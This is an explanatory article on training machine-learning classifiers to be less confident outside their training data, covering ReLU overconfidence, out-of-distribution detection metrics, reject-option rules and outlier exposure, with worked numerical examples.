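# Penalising extrapolation beyond training coverage: how to train models to be less confident outside their data, and whether it works

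## What it means to penalise extrapolation

A penalty on extrapolation is a term added to a machine-learning model's training objective to make the model less confident on inputs unlike its training data. Without this term, a model returns an answer, often a confident one, for any input in the right format. Researchers have studied the problem most thoroughly in image classifiers, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work.

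Suppose a classifier sorts small colour photographs into ten kinds of object, including aeroplanes, cars, birds and cats. Its last step, the softmax, turns ten raw scores (logits) into ten positive numbers that add up to one, and people read the largest as the model's confidence. A photograph of a house number fits none of the ten labels, and the classifier has no other label to give it. The most appropriate output would be 10% for each label, but the classifier can instead give "truck" 99%.

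*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) measured the mean confidence of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs. It was 95% on ordinary test photographs, 80% on house numbers and 83% on smoothed random noise. An average of 80% can include many individual predictions near certainty, and real photographs can produce them. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) gathered 2,000 natural images of things outside a classifier's list of classes, keeping only those that one particular network had labelled with high confidence. Because the images were selected for failure, they don't show how common the failure is, but networks not used in the selection also failed on them.

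### Why ordinary training allows it

The usual training loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, the average over the training examples of $-\log p_{y_i}(x_i)$, where $p_{y_i}(x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label of example $i$. Two networks that give the same probabilities on all the training photographs have the same loss, even if they disagree on every other input, so minimising the loss does not favour the network that is less confident on those other inputs. The network's output for a house number is a by-product of its architecture and the path the optimiser took.

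The by-product is not harmless in ReLU networks, a very common family. The hidden units in these networks compute $\max(0, t)$, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Hein and colleagues proved that if you multiply almost any input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$, the softmax confidence in some single class tends to 1.

Each hidden unit is either on or off, and for a fixed pattern of on and off units the network is a single affine map, $f(x) = Vx + a$. The network therefore divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, with one such map on each. A straight line that leaves a convex region cannot re-enter it, and there are finitely many regions, so the ray $\alpha x$ stays in one region once $\alpha$ is large enough. In that region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the $k$-th row of $V$, so it is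 linear in $\alpha$ with slope $\langle v_k, x\rangle$. Unless two classes have the same slope, the gap between the logit with the largest slope and every other logit grows without bound, and the softmax confidence approaches 1.

A small gap between logits is enough to produce high confidence. If the largest of ten logits exceeds each of the other nine by $\alpha$, the softmax confidence is $1/(1 + 9e^{-\alpha})$, which is 23% at $\alpha = 1$, 94% at $\alpha = 5$ and over 99% at $\alpha = 7$.

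The only condition is that no two rows of $V$ are identical, and Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it. They also point out that adjusting the finished network's output doesn't help. Dividing all the logits by a constant is a common way to soften overconfident predictions, but confidence still approaches 1, only farther from the data. A rule that rejects low-confidence answers doesn't catch these answers, because their confidence is high. Not all classifiers behave this way. In a radial basis function network, the logits are sums of bumps centred on the training points. Every bump fades with distance, so far from the data all the logits approach zero and the output approaches 10% for each class.

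The theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, so it doesn't strictly apply to photographs, whose pixel values are bounded, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. They tried the construction anyway, scaling up random noise images until the CIFAR-10 classifier reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1. When they forced the pixels back into the valid range, the classifier was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images. Other inputs, such as time, are unbounded. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the result to models that forecast a patient's disease score using time as one of the inputs, and finds that predictions settle into their limiting behaviour only a few years beyond the last observations.

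The proof also requires piecewise-linear units, but many current networks use smooth ones such as the GELU. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained 15 small GELU networks to reproduce $x^2$ between −3 and 3. The outputs of 14 diverged as the input moved away from this range in either direction, because a GELU unit flattens out on only one side, and some units stay active on the left and others on the right. These networks predict a number and report no confidence, so the experiment only makes it plausible that smooth classifiers behave like ReLU ones.

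However, there is evidence that networks can become less confident as inputs move away from the training data. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that predictions on high-dimensional inputs, such as photographs and product reviews, tend to drift towards a constant as the inputs become less like the training data. This constant is roughly the best guess a network could make while ignoring its input, which for ten equally common classes means 10% each. They saw the trend across eight datasets, three loss functions and two families of architecture. Their explanation is that unfamiliar inputs line up poorly with the learned weights, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the layers and the network's fixed offsets determine the output. Adversarial inputs, which are optimised to cause errors, were an exception.

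Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two findings by arguing that runaway behaviour occurs only in regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation. This doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because a softmax output can still approach its maximum of 1. More likely, the findings differ because the two groups moved away from the training data in different ways. Hein and colleagues scaled inputs along a ray, while Kang and colleagues rotated digits, added noise or replaced photographs with sketches, then averaged over whole datasets. A network can also become less confident away from its training data and still be too confident. For example, 80% confidence on house numbers is lower than 95% but still far above 10%.

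### Coverage, shift and two kinds of uncertainty

*Coverage* means the part of the input space where the training data are dense enough to determine the right output. Rocha and colleagues give the example of a sawtooth curve with fifty teeth. A ReLU network can represent the curve exactly, but if the training data include only three teeth, it will not reproduce the other forty-seven, so coverage ends with the third tooth. In another of their examples, a ReLU network that learns $|x|$ from an interval around zero remains correct, with essentially no error, arbitrarily far outside that interval. A penalty on all predictions far from the data would therefore suppress correct answers as well as wrong ones.

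An *in-distribution* input comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and an *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input comes from a different one. An input can be in-distribution without being well covered by the training data. For example, a photograph of a rare dog breed from behind may be in-distribution even though the training data contain too few similar images to determine its label.

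Two kinds of distribution shift matter here. Under *covariate shift*, the inputs look different but the correct labels are still among those the model was built to give, as with a blurred photograph of a dog. Formally, $p(x)$ changes while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda on accidents in machine learning, warns that this is a strong assumption and that nobody can test it without labels from the new setting. Under *semantic shift*, the input belongs to no class in the training set. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives users' selfies. A model should clearly have low confidence on the selfie. It is less clear whether it should on the blurred dog, and researchers disagree about which shifted inputs a model should reject.

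*Near-OOD* inputs closely resemble the training data, while *far-OOD* inputs barely resemble it. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) counts images from the related dataset CIFAR-100 as near. These include pickup trucks, which are not in CIFAR-10 but resemble its cars and trucks. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, a much larger photo dataset, the survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) lists handwritten digits and close-ups of textures as far. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023), a benchmark for medical tables, creates near-OOD cases by splitting one dataset on a feature such as the patient's gender, and far-OOD cases by using a different dataset. Far cases are usually easier to detect, so testing a method only on them is a weak test.

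The last pair of terms distinguishes two reasons a model might be unsure. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the thing predicted, and more data won't remove it. A scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7 stays ambiguous however many digits the model has seen. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from limited data or knowledge, as when a digit classifier meets a letter from an unfamiliar script, and more data could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, introduce the distinction and survey attempts to formalise it. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) points out that what counts as reducible depends on what one counts as knowledge. For example, a second photograph of the scrawl, taken while it was being written, might show which digit was meant. The distinction matters for a penalty on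 extrapolation because a softmax output of 50% for "1" and 50% for "7" doesn't show whether the digit is ambiguous or the network has never seen anything like it.

### The general form of the objective

Most of the training objectives that try to fix this have the same skeleton:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)\;+\;\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\;C\big(f(z)\big)$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary task loss on the training data. In the right-hand term, $z$ is a point outside the data, $q$ is the distribution that supplies such points, $C$ grows with the model's confidence, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ scales the term. Hein and colleagues take $C$ to be the logarithm of the largest class probability. This is about −0.01 when the model is 99% confident and −2.30 when it gives each of ten classes 10%, so flattening a confident prediction lowers $C$ by 2.29. Raising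 the probability of a correct label from 10% to 99% lowers the cross-entropy by the same amount, so with $\lambda = 1$ the objective gives uncertainty outside the data about as much weight as accuracy on the training data.

The formula leaves three things open.

- Where the outside points come from. Hein and colleagues used synthetic noise, while Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used large collections of real images and text.
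- What output is wanted there. Equal probability for every class is the usual target, but it could be the overall class frequencies, an explicit "don't know" or, for an agent choosing actions, a low estimate of the reward.
- How large $\lambda$ is. Hein and colleagues set it to 1; Hendrycks and colleagues, in the outlier exposure work, used 0.5 for images and 1 for text.

The choice of $q$ deserves the most suspicion, because the new term constrains the model only where $q$ puts points, just as the old one constrains it only where there is training data. Elsewhere, the model's confidence depends on how well the training generalises. Hein and colleagues tested this with the strongest version of their training, which searches around each noise image for the point where the model is most confident and penalises the confidence there. The median factor by which noise had to be scaled to reach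 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. The penalty moved the overconfidence further out on CIFAR-10 but removed it on neither dataset, as the theorem implies for any ReLU network, however it is trained.

### Calibration, AUROC and FPR95

Testing whether a penalty has worked requires at least two different measurements. Suppose a classifier receives ten inputs, six in-distribution and four outliers, and its highest class probability serves as the score.

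| Input | Source | Confidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | in-distribution | 99% | right |
| 2 | in-distribution | 97% | right |
| 3 | in-distribution | 95% | right |
| 4 | in-distribution | 93% | right |
| 5 | outlier | 92% | wrong |
| 6 | in-distribution | 80% | right |
| 7 | outlier | 70% | wrong |
| 8 | in-distribution | 60% | wrong |
| 9 | outlier | 50% | wrong |
| 10 | outlier | 30% | wrong |

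*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. Among all the answers that a calibrated model gives at 80% confidence, 80% are correct. Ten inputs are too few to check each confidence level, but comparing mean confidence with accuracy gives a rough check. On the six in-distribution inputs, the model is well calibrated, with a mean confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 83%. Over all ten inputs, including the four outliers, it is badly overconfident, with a mean confidence of 77% and an accuracy of 50%.

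*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector scores a random outlier as more unusual than a random in-distribution example. Here, more unusual means lower confidence. Six in-distribution inputs and four outliers make 24 pairs. The outlier at 92% has lower confidence than four of the six in-distribution inputs, the one at 70% has lower confidence than five, and the other two have lower confidence than all six. The outlier therefore has the lower confidence in 21 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 87.5%, compared with 50% for chance.

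*FPR95* is the share of outliers wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution examples. There are only six in-distribution examples here, so accepting 95% means accepting all six, which requires lowering the threshold to 60%. Two of the four outliers pass it, so FPR95 is 50%. This definition follows *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark above. Some papers, including the one by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, swap the roles and report the share of in-distribution examples wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the outliers. For the ten inputs here, that would be two in six, or 33%. The swap doesn't change AUROC, but FPR95 figures from different papers may not be comparable.

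AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores. Halving every confidence in the table would leave both unchanged but make calibration on the familiar inputs much worse. A training method can therefore improve detection but leave the probabilities too poorly calibrated to use, or the reverse.

### Where the idea comes from

In 1970 C. K. Chow studied a simpler version of the problem: when a classifier should decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates his rule. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a penalty of $c$. If the most likely class has probability $p$, the average penalty for answering is $1 - p$, so the classifier should answer only when $p$ exceeds $1 - c$. With $c = 0.2$, the threshold is 80%. The rule is optimal if the probabilities are right, and Chow assumed they were known.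 *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites later work in which the rule does poorly when the estimated probabilities contain significant errors. We should expect large errors far from the training data.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* put this problem on the AI safety research agenda in 2016. It proposed building models that often perform well on a new distribution and also signal when they are performing badly, so that the system can act conservatively or ask a person. One suggested project was a speech recogniser whose confidence stays accurate on noisy or accented speech, without performing worse on the original training set. A penalty on confidence is meant to provide the warning signal, and whether it also improves the predictions varies by method.

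*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) tested a detector that needs no special training. It takes an ordinary classifier and flags inputs with a low maximum softmax probability, the score in the table above. A classifier for handwritten digits was badly overconfident on pure random noise, averaging 91%. But its confidence was usually even higher on real digits, so the detector reached an AUROC of 90% on the noise. The detector could fail on text. A network trained to label parts of speech in newspaper articles averaged 93% confidence on blog posts, a near-OOD case, and the AUROC was only 61%. Trained penalties have to beat this baseline. Outlier exposure targets the same score by training the network to give a lower maximum probability on a large set of collected outliers.

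## Deciding what the model should do outside its data

A penalty needs a target, so someone has to decide what the model should output where the training data don't determine the right answer. The usual target for a classifier is equal probability for every class, but this suits some inputs better than others and doesn't suit some kinds of model at all.

### Five possible answers

Suppose a classifier trained to recognise dogs receives a photograph of a dog in a dim room. "Dog" is still the correct label, so the model should classify the photograph, with as much confidence as its accuracy on dim photographs justifies. If it is right on 80% of them, training it to give each of ten classes a probability of 10% discards a correct answer four times in five.

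The model should *reject* a photograph of a house number, which fits none of its labels. It signals rejection by giving every label equal probability. When the highest probability is low, a program passes the photograph to a person.

A regression model predicts a number, so it has no classes to spread its probability over, but it can *fall back on a prior*, which is what one would predict before seeing any data. Suppose a model estimates how far a drug lowers blood pressure. Experience with similar drugs suggests a mean reduction of 8 points, with a standard deviation of 5, and individual patients vary around the mean with a standard deviation of 10. By the standard Bayesian formula, the prior counts as much as $10^2/5^2 = 4$ patients. For an age group with 36 patients and an average reduction of 14, the estimate is $(36 \times 14 + 4 \times 8)/40 = 13.4$, give or take 1.6. For a group with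 a single patient, whose reduction was 14, it is 9.2, give or take 4.5. For a group with no patients, it is the prior, 8, give or take 5. If the drug works differently in very old people, 8 is still wrong, but the doctor can see from the wide margin that the estimate is uncertain.

An agent should usually *avoid unfamiliar actions*. Giving every action equal probability in an unfamiliar situation would mean acting at random. Suppose an agent learns from a log of past decisions, estimates the reward of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. It estimates 6 for an action that appears thousands of times in the log, and 9, give or take 5, for one that hardly appears. The 9 may be too high, because choosing the maximum favours overestimates. Subtracting the uncertainty lowers it to 4, so the agent chooses the familiar action. Lowering an estimated value or reward in proportion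 to its uncertainty is called *pessimism*. It only helps if at least one familiar action is acceptable.

When a question falls outside its training data, a language model should *abstain*, which means declining to answer or saying that it doesn't know. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and giving every token equal probability would produce gibberish. To write "I don't know", it has to give those particular words high probability. Training therefore has to score the answer as a whole.

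### The case for fading to equal probabilities

*Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* (Liu and Ziebart, 2014) shows that equal probability is more than a convention for classifiers, deriving it from a worst-case argument about covariate shift. The training inputs have density $P_{\text{src}}(x)$ (for "source"), and the inputs seen in use have density $P_{\text{trg}}(x)$ (for "target").

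They treat prediction as a game. A predictor chooses label probabilities $\hat P(y \mid x)$, and then an adversary chooses the true ones, $\check P(y \mid x)$, to make the predictor's loss on target inputs as large as possible:

$$\min_{\hat P}\;\max_{\check P \in \Xi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\text{trg}},\; y \sim \check P(\cdot \mid x)}\big[-\log \hat P(y \mid x)\big]$$

The set $\Xi$ limits the adversary to label probabilities that reproduce the training-data averages of a list of features $f(x, y)$, such as the mean brightness of the photographs labelled "dog". Outside the training data, the adversary can choose any label probabilities.

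If the adversary moved first, the predictor's best reply would be to copy the adversary's probabilities, and its loss would equal their entropy, which measures how evenly they are spread. A theorem by Grünwald and Dawid (2004), on which Liu and Ziebart rely, shows that the order of moves makes no difference to the solution. The best prediction is therefore the most evenly spread one that still matches the training averages. It maximises

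$$\sum_x P_{\text{trg}}(x) \sum_y -\hat P(y \mid x)\log \hat P(y \mid x) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_x P_{\text{src}}(x)\sum_y \hat P(y \mid x) f(x,y) = c,$$

where $c$ holds the measured averages. The entropy counts over target inputs, but the constraint counts over training inputs, and this mismatch produces the result. With multipliers $\theta$ for the averages and $\mu(x)$ for the requirement that probabilities sum to one, setting the derivative with respect to $\hat P(y \mid x)$ to zero gives

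$$-P_{\text{trg}}(x)\big[\log \hat P(y \mid x) + 1\big] + P_{\text{src}}(x)\,\theta \cdot f(x,y) + \mu(x) = 0.$$

Dividing by $P_{\text{trg}}(x)$ and collecting everything that doesn't depend on $y$ into a normalising constant leaves

$$\hat P(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(\frac{P_{\text{src}}(x)}{P_{\text{trg}}(x)}\;\theta \cdot f(x,y)\right).$$

The density ratio scales the score $\theta \cdot f(x,y)$, which is the model's evidence for label $y$. If the ratio is 1 everywhere, the model is ordinary logistic regression. *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2017) states more generally that without a shift, the worst-case problem is equivalent to ordinary training.

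Suppose there are two classes, cat and dog, and the score for "cat" exceeds the score for "dog" by 4 in each of three photographs. The probability of "cat" is $1/(1 + e^{-4r})$, where $r$ is the ratio. The table gives the loss in bits, so a prediction of 50% always has a loss of 1.

| Ratio of training to target density | Probability of "cat" | Loss if it is a cat | Loss if it is a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
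| 1 | 98.2% | 0.03 | 5.80 |
| 0.1 | 59.9% | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| 0.01 | 51.0% | 0.97 | 1.03 |

At a ratio of 0.01, photographs like this one are a hundred times more common in use than in training. The adversary can change their labels with little effect on the training averages, so the predictor keeps its predictions for them close to 50%. Where the training density is zero, the prediction is exactly 50%.

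The model still prefers "cat" in all three rows. For a given $\theta$, multiplying the evidence by a positive number changes the confidence but never the order of the classes, so fading makes no individual answer more accurate. It does limit the loss from wrong answers. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) cites a guarantee that, as long as the true labels match the training averages, the expected loss on target inputs is at most the entropy there. The model's errors are then on average no worse than its stated uncertainty implies.

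Liu and Ziebart compared their robust classifier with ordinary logistic regression and with *importance weighting*, a standard correction for covariate shift that weights each training example in proportion to $P_{\text{trg}}/P_{\text{src}}$. When the two distributions differ a lot, a few examples with enormous weights dominate importance weighting, and the predictions become overconfident. They drew 50 artificially biased training samples from each of four small public datasets. The robust classifier's average loss was below 1 bit on all four, which is better than always predicting 50%. The other two methods did significantly worse than that baseline on three of the datasets, even with heavy regularisation (an extra term that keeps the parameters small). On the fourth, a dataset of nursery-school applications, they beat the robust classifier because the patterns they extrapolated happened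 to hold.

In the nursery result, the prediction fades because the adversary may choose any labels where training data are missing. Equal probability is the right answer there only if the designer assumes nothing about how the pattern continues. A designer who believes that some pattern carries over can add it as a constraint on the adversary. Liu and Ziebart prove that their method becomes importance weighting if all the reweighted training averages are assumed to carry over, and they show that weaker assumptions give confidence over a smaller region. Most people would make such an assumption about the dog in the dim room, because dimming the light doesn't change what the animal is.

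The formula needs both densities. Liu and Ziebart treat estimating them as a separate problem, and it is hard to do for photographs. A penalty on chosen outside points avoids the estimate, because whoever trains the model chooses directly where confidence should fall. The derivation also assumes that one of the listed labels is correct, so it doesn't cover the house number.

### When outliers can be detected at all

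To reject the house number, a model must tell it apart from photographs like those it was trained on. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies when a model can learn to do this from in-distribution examples alone. In use, the model receives a mixture in which an unknown share $\alpha$ of inputs are outliers, and it must name each input's class or answer "outlier". Detection is *learnable* over a family of such mixtures if some algorithm, given enough training examples, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest error its type of model can achieve on each mixture in the family.

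Detection isn't learnable for any useful type of model if it has to work over all possible mixtures of inputs from inside and outside the training distribution. The simplest obstacle is overlap, where some inputs could come from either source. For example, a detector might have to accept dogs and reject wolves that look exactly like the huskies in its training set. Accepting everything gives an error of 10% if 10% of the inputs are wolves, and rejecting everything gives the same error if 90% are. But the training set contains only dogs and is the same in both cases, so training can't determine which policy is better. A detector that always accepts has an error of 90% in the second case.

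The error of any fixed classifier is $(1-\alpha)$ times its error on in-distribution inputs plus $\alpha$ times its error on outliers, so it is a straight line in $\alpha$. In the wolf example, the lowest achievable error is the smaller of $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, which rises to 50% and then falls, so no single classifier can achieve it at every $\alpha$. Fang and colleagues prove that detection fails in this way whenever in-distribution inputs and outliers overlap and the model family can bring each of the two errors, taken separately, arbitrarily close to zero.

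Detection can be unlearnable even if outliers never coincide with in-distribution inputs, as long as they may lie arbitrarily close to them. It is unlearnable if the type of model can accept infinitely many inputs and has a finite *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension is normally enough to guarantee learning. In detection, roughly speaking, outliers can sit in any gap between the in-distribution inputs, and a model of limited flexibility can't draw a boundary around every possible pattern of gaps. For fully connected ReLU networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

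Digital photographs meet that condition, but the guarantee helps little in practice because it applies only in the limit of unlimited training data. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values with 256 levels each, so there are $256^{3072}$ possible images.

Other conditions are more useful:

- If outliers always lie at least some fixed distance from the in-distribution inputs, detection is learnable with a suitable type of model. A detector that measures the distance to the nearest training examples succeeds in the limit, provided the inputs are bounded and the familiar classes are themselves learnable. Fang and colleagues use this fixed distance as their definition of far-OOD.
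- If there are only finitely many possible in-distribution sources, detection is learnable exactly when, for each source, one classifier comes close to the best possible error on both the familiar inputs and every kind of outlier that may accompany them.

Near-OOD detection may involve overlap, in which case it may not be learnable, and Fang and colleagues leave the general question open.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis for AUROC, which doesn't depend on the unknown share of outliers because it compares one outlier with one in-distribution example at a time. They again found that detection isn't learnable in general. Suppose the training data contains huskies, which resemble wolves, and Shibas, which resemble foxes. The best ranking puts huskies low if the outliers are wolves, but Shibas low if they are foxes.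 Training data with neither wolves nor foxes gives no basis for choosing between the two rankings. Fang and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

These theorems don't apply directly to a model that also trains on auxiliary outliers, which are examples from outside the training distribution used to teach it low confidence. These examples give the model extra information about where outliers lie, but they help only to the extent that they resemble the outliers that turn up later.

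### Uncertainty about the label is not foreignness

Even where detection is possible in principle, a classifier's confidence may be the wrong quantity to use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a classifier's output measures uncertainty about which of the known labels applies, not whether the input comes from a different distribution. That uncertainty can be high for an input from the training distribution and low for one from outside it.

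In their first experiment, they trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. Then they gave it photographs of dogs, a class left out of training. The dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats in the network's internal features, the numbers its last layer uses to choose a label. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average relative to the normal spread, reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. The network could separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks without features that distinguish cats from dogs, so training didn't push it to learn them. Its confidence is computed from the same features, so it can't reflect the difference either.

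The failure is especially likely with only three classes, so Li and colleagues also tested networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with outliers from classes that ImageNet lacks. To estimate the best possible detection, they trained a linear classifier on features from both the ImageNet images and the outliers, whereas ordinary detectors are built without access to the outliers. Even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than five points below perfect. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a non-linear detector might separate more. Ordinary detectors did considerably worse than the linear classifier, mainly because they had no way to identify the relevant features. Keeping only the most relevant features raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by over ten points on average, but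 those features differed between sets of outliers.

The next experiment concerns familiar inputs that can be mistaken for outliers. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, but many photographs show objects from several classes, such as a desk with both a keyboard and a mug. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these photographs. The networks were much less certain about them than about other ImageNet photographs, as they should be, since more than one label is correct. But the detectors then struggled to distinguish them from real outliers, with an AUROC of only about 60%. The networks also made the opposite error, being as confident on images of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as on ordinary photographs.

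They report a similar failure with text. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another had an FPR95 of over 95% on a second dataset, SNLI. This is less serious than it looks because SNLI poses the same task with the same three labels, so the model is right to accept SNLI examples if it judges them correctly.

How much the confusion matters depends on what happens to uncertain inputs. If a person reviews every low-confidence photograph, sending them the keyboard and mug does little harm, and they may even add the missing label. Calling a dog a cat with high confidence is worse, because nobody will check it. A penalty is supposed to prevent this second error. Penalising confidence on auxiliary outliers pushes the network to learn what separates dogs from cats, but only if the outliers include dogs or something like them.

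Li and colleagues doubt that this is a general solution. They found that adding an "other" class helps only with outliers similar to those used in training, that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as models train on more familiar data, and that outlier exposure reduces accuracy under covariate shift.

### Which shifted inputs to reject

Li and colleagues conclude that developers should choose deliberately between training a model to perform well despite a shift and training it to detect the shift. They argue that for noisy photographs, or scans from a different hospital, people mostly want the model to perform well. Designers even build networks so that such changes don't affect the output. A convolutional network, for instance, responds to an object in much the same way wherever it appears in the image. Training the same network to signal the change works against that design.

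The argument is persuasive for mild shifts, but some shifts leave the correct label unchanged and still sharply reduce the model's accuracy. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, displayed 2,000 pictures on a screen and took about 200,000 photographs of them under different lighting and camera settings. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, was right on 86.3% of the originals. With the camera on automatic exposure, its accuracy on photographs of the same pictures fell to 32.2%, so a system that acted on its answers would usually be wrong.

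Some researchers respond by declaring certain kinds of shift out-of-distribution in advance. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied a skin lesion classifier and counted photographs with ink marks or colour charts as outliers, although the marks don't change the correct diagnosis. They did so because the marks degrade the classifier's performance and can be found only in the image, not in the patient's record. They also say that nobody can draw an absolute boundary for "out-of-distribution" in advance, because that would require a perfect detector. Detectors can also apply such a rule unevenly. In their results, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink.

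Averly and Chao (2023) define the boundary by whether the model fails. As Baek and colleagues describe this definition, the system should accept every familiar or covariate-shifted input that the model classifies correctly, and reject every input that the model gets wrong or that comes from an unknown class. Whether a photograph counts as out-of-distribution can therefore depend on the model.

Chow's rule for declining to answer shows why this is reasonable. As before, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for a rejection. ResNet-50's average penalty for answering the automatic-exposure photographs is 0.68, so it is better to reject the whole set. DINOv2-g, a much larger network pretrained on more data, was right on 84.3% of the same photographs. Its average penalty for answering is 0.16, so rejecting the whole set would be worse.

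The choice of definition also changes which detectors perform well. Baek and colleagues compared five. ViM, one of the newer ones, was the best at recognising unknown classes but among the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones on the shifted photographs. It accepted many photographs taken with settings at which the classifier's accuracy was close to zero. The maximum softmax probability, the oldest of the five, was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, because it measures doubt about the label. Li and colleagues' objection therefore applies to using confidence to detect inputs unlike the training data, but much less to using it to detect errors.

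Defining out-of-distribution inputs as those the model gets wrong works better for testing a model than for training one. Finding them among shifted inputs requires correct labels, and the set changes whenever the model does. A developer who has those labels can also train the model on them. Baek and colleagues tried this by replacing half of the ordinary photographs in a final round of training with ones taken under varied light and camera settings. Accuracy on new shifted photographs rose from 49.6% to 55.8%, and accuracy on the originals stayed at about 86%. A penalty that pushed the model towards equal probabilities on the same photographs would have trained it not to favour any class, including the correct one. Photographs of unknown classes have no correct label for the model to learn, so low confidence is a reasonable target for them.

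## Training on collected outliers

To make a model less confident on unknown classes, developers can collect examples of such classes and train on them. In *outlier exposure*, an added loss pushes the model's predictions on these outliers towards equal probability for every class. Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the method in 2018, hoping the model would learn general signs of unfamiliarity that carry over to outliers it had never seen. Later experiments suggest that this works best when the new outliers resemble the ones used in training, so the choice of outliers matters more than the form of the loss.

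### The procedure

1. Choose the outliers. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small photographs from the web. For larger photographs, they used a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, and for text, sentences from Wikipedia.
2. Remove overlap. An outlier that belongs to a known class teaches the model to doubt a correct answer, and one that reappears in the test set makes the test too easy. Hendrycks and colleagues deleted every CIFAR image from 80 Million Tiny Images. They also deleted the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes from the larger version, because these included both known classes and test outliers.
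3. Mix the batches. Each training step uses one batch of labelled examples and one batch of outliers.
4. Add the losses. The total is the ordinary cross-entropy on the labelled batch plus λ times the outlier loss on the other batch, and one gradient step reduces the sum.
5. Either fine-tune a finished classifier in this way or train a new one from scratch.

Fine-tuning with outliers takes little computation. Hendrycks and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network normally for 100 epochs (passes through the labelled data) and then fine-tuned it with outliers for 10. Many of their experiments used only about 1% of the 80 million images. Fine-tuning raised the error rate on ordinary photographs from 5.16% to 5.27%. At a threshold that catches 95% of outliers, the share of ordinary photographs wrongly flagged fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. Training from scratch with outliers did better on both measures,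 with an error rate of 4.26% and 6.2% of ordinary photographs wrongly flagged, but it takes longer and sometimes needs more memory.

### What the loss does to a prediction

For $K$ classes, the outlier loss is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$ and the prediction $p$:

$$H(\mathcal{U};p) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k$$

Suppose a ten-class model sees a school bus, which is not among its classes, and gives "truck" 90% and each of the other nine labels 1.1%. The loss is $-\frac{1}{10}(\ln 0.9 + 9\ln 0.0111)$, or about 4.06 nats (units of natural logarithm). If the model gave "truck" 99% and split the rest evenly, the loss would be 6.12. The loss is lowest when the model gives every class 10%, at $\ln 10$, or about 2.30.

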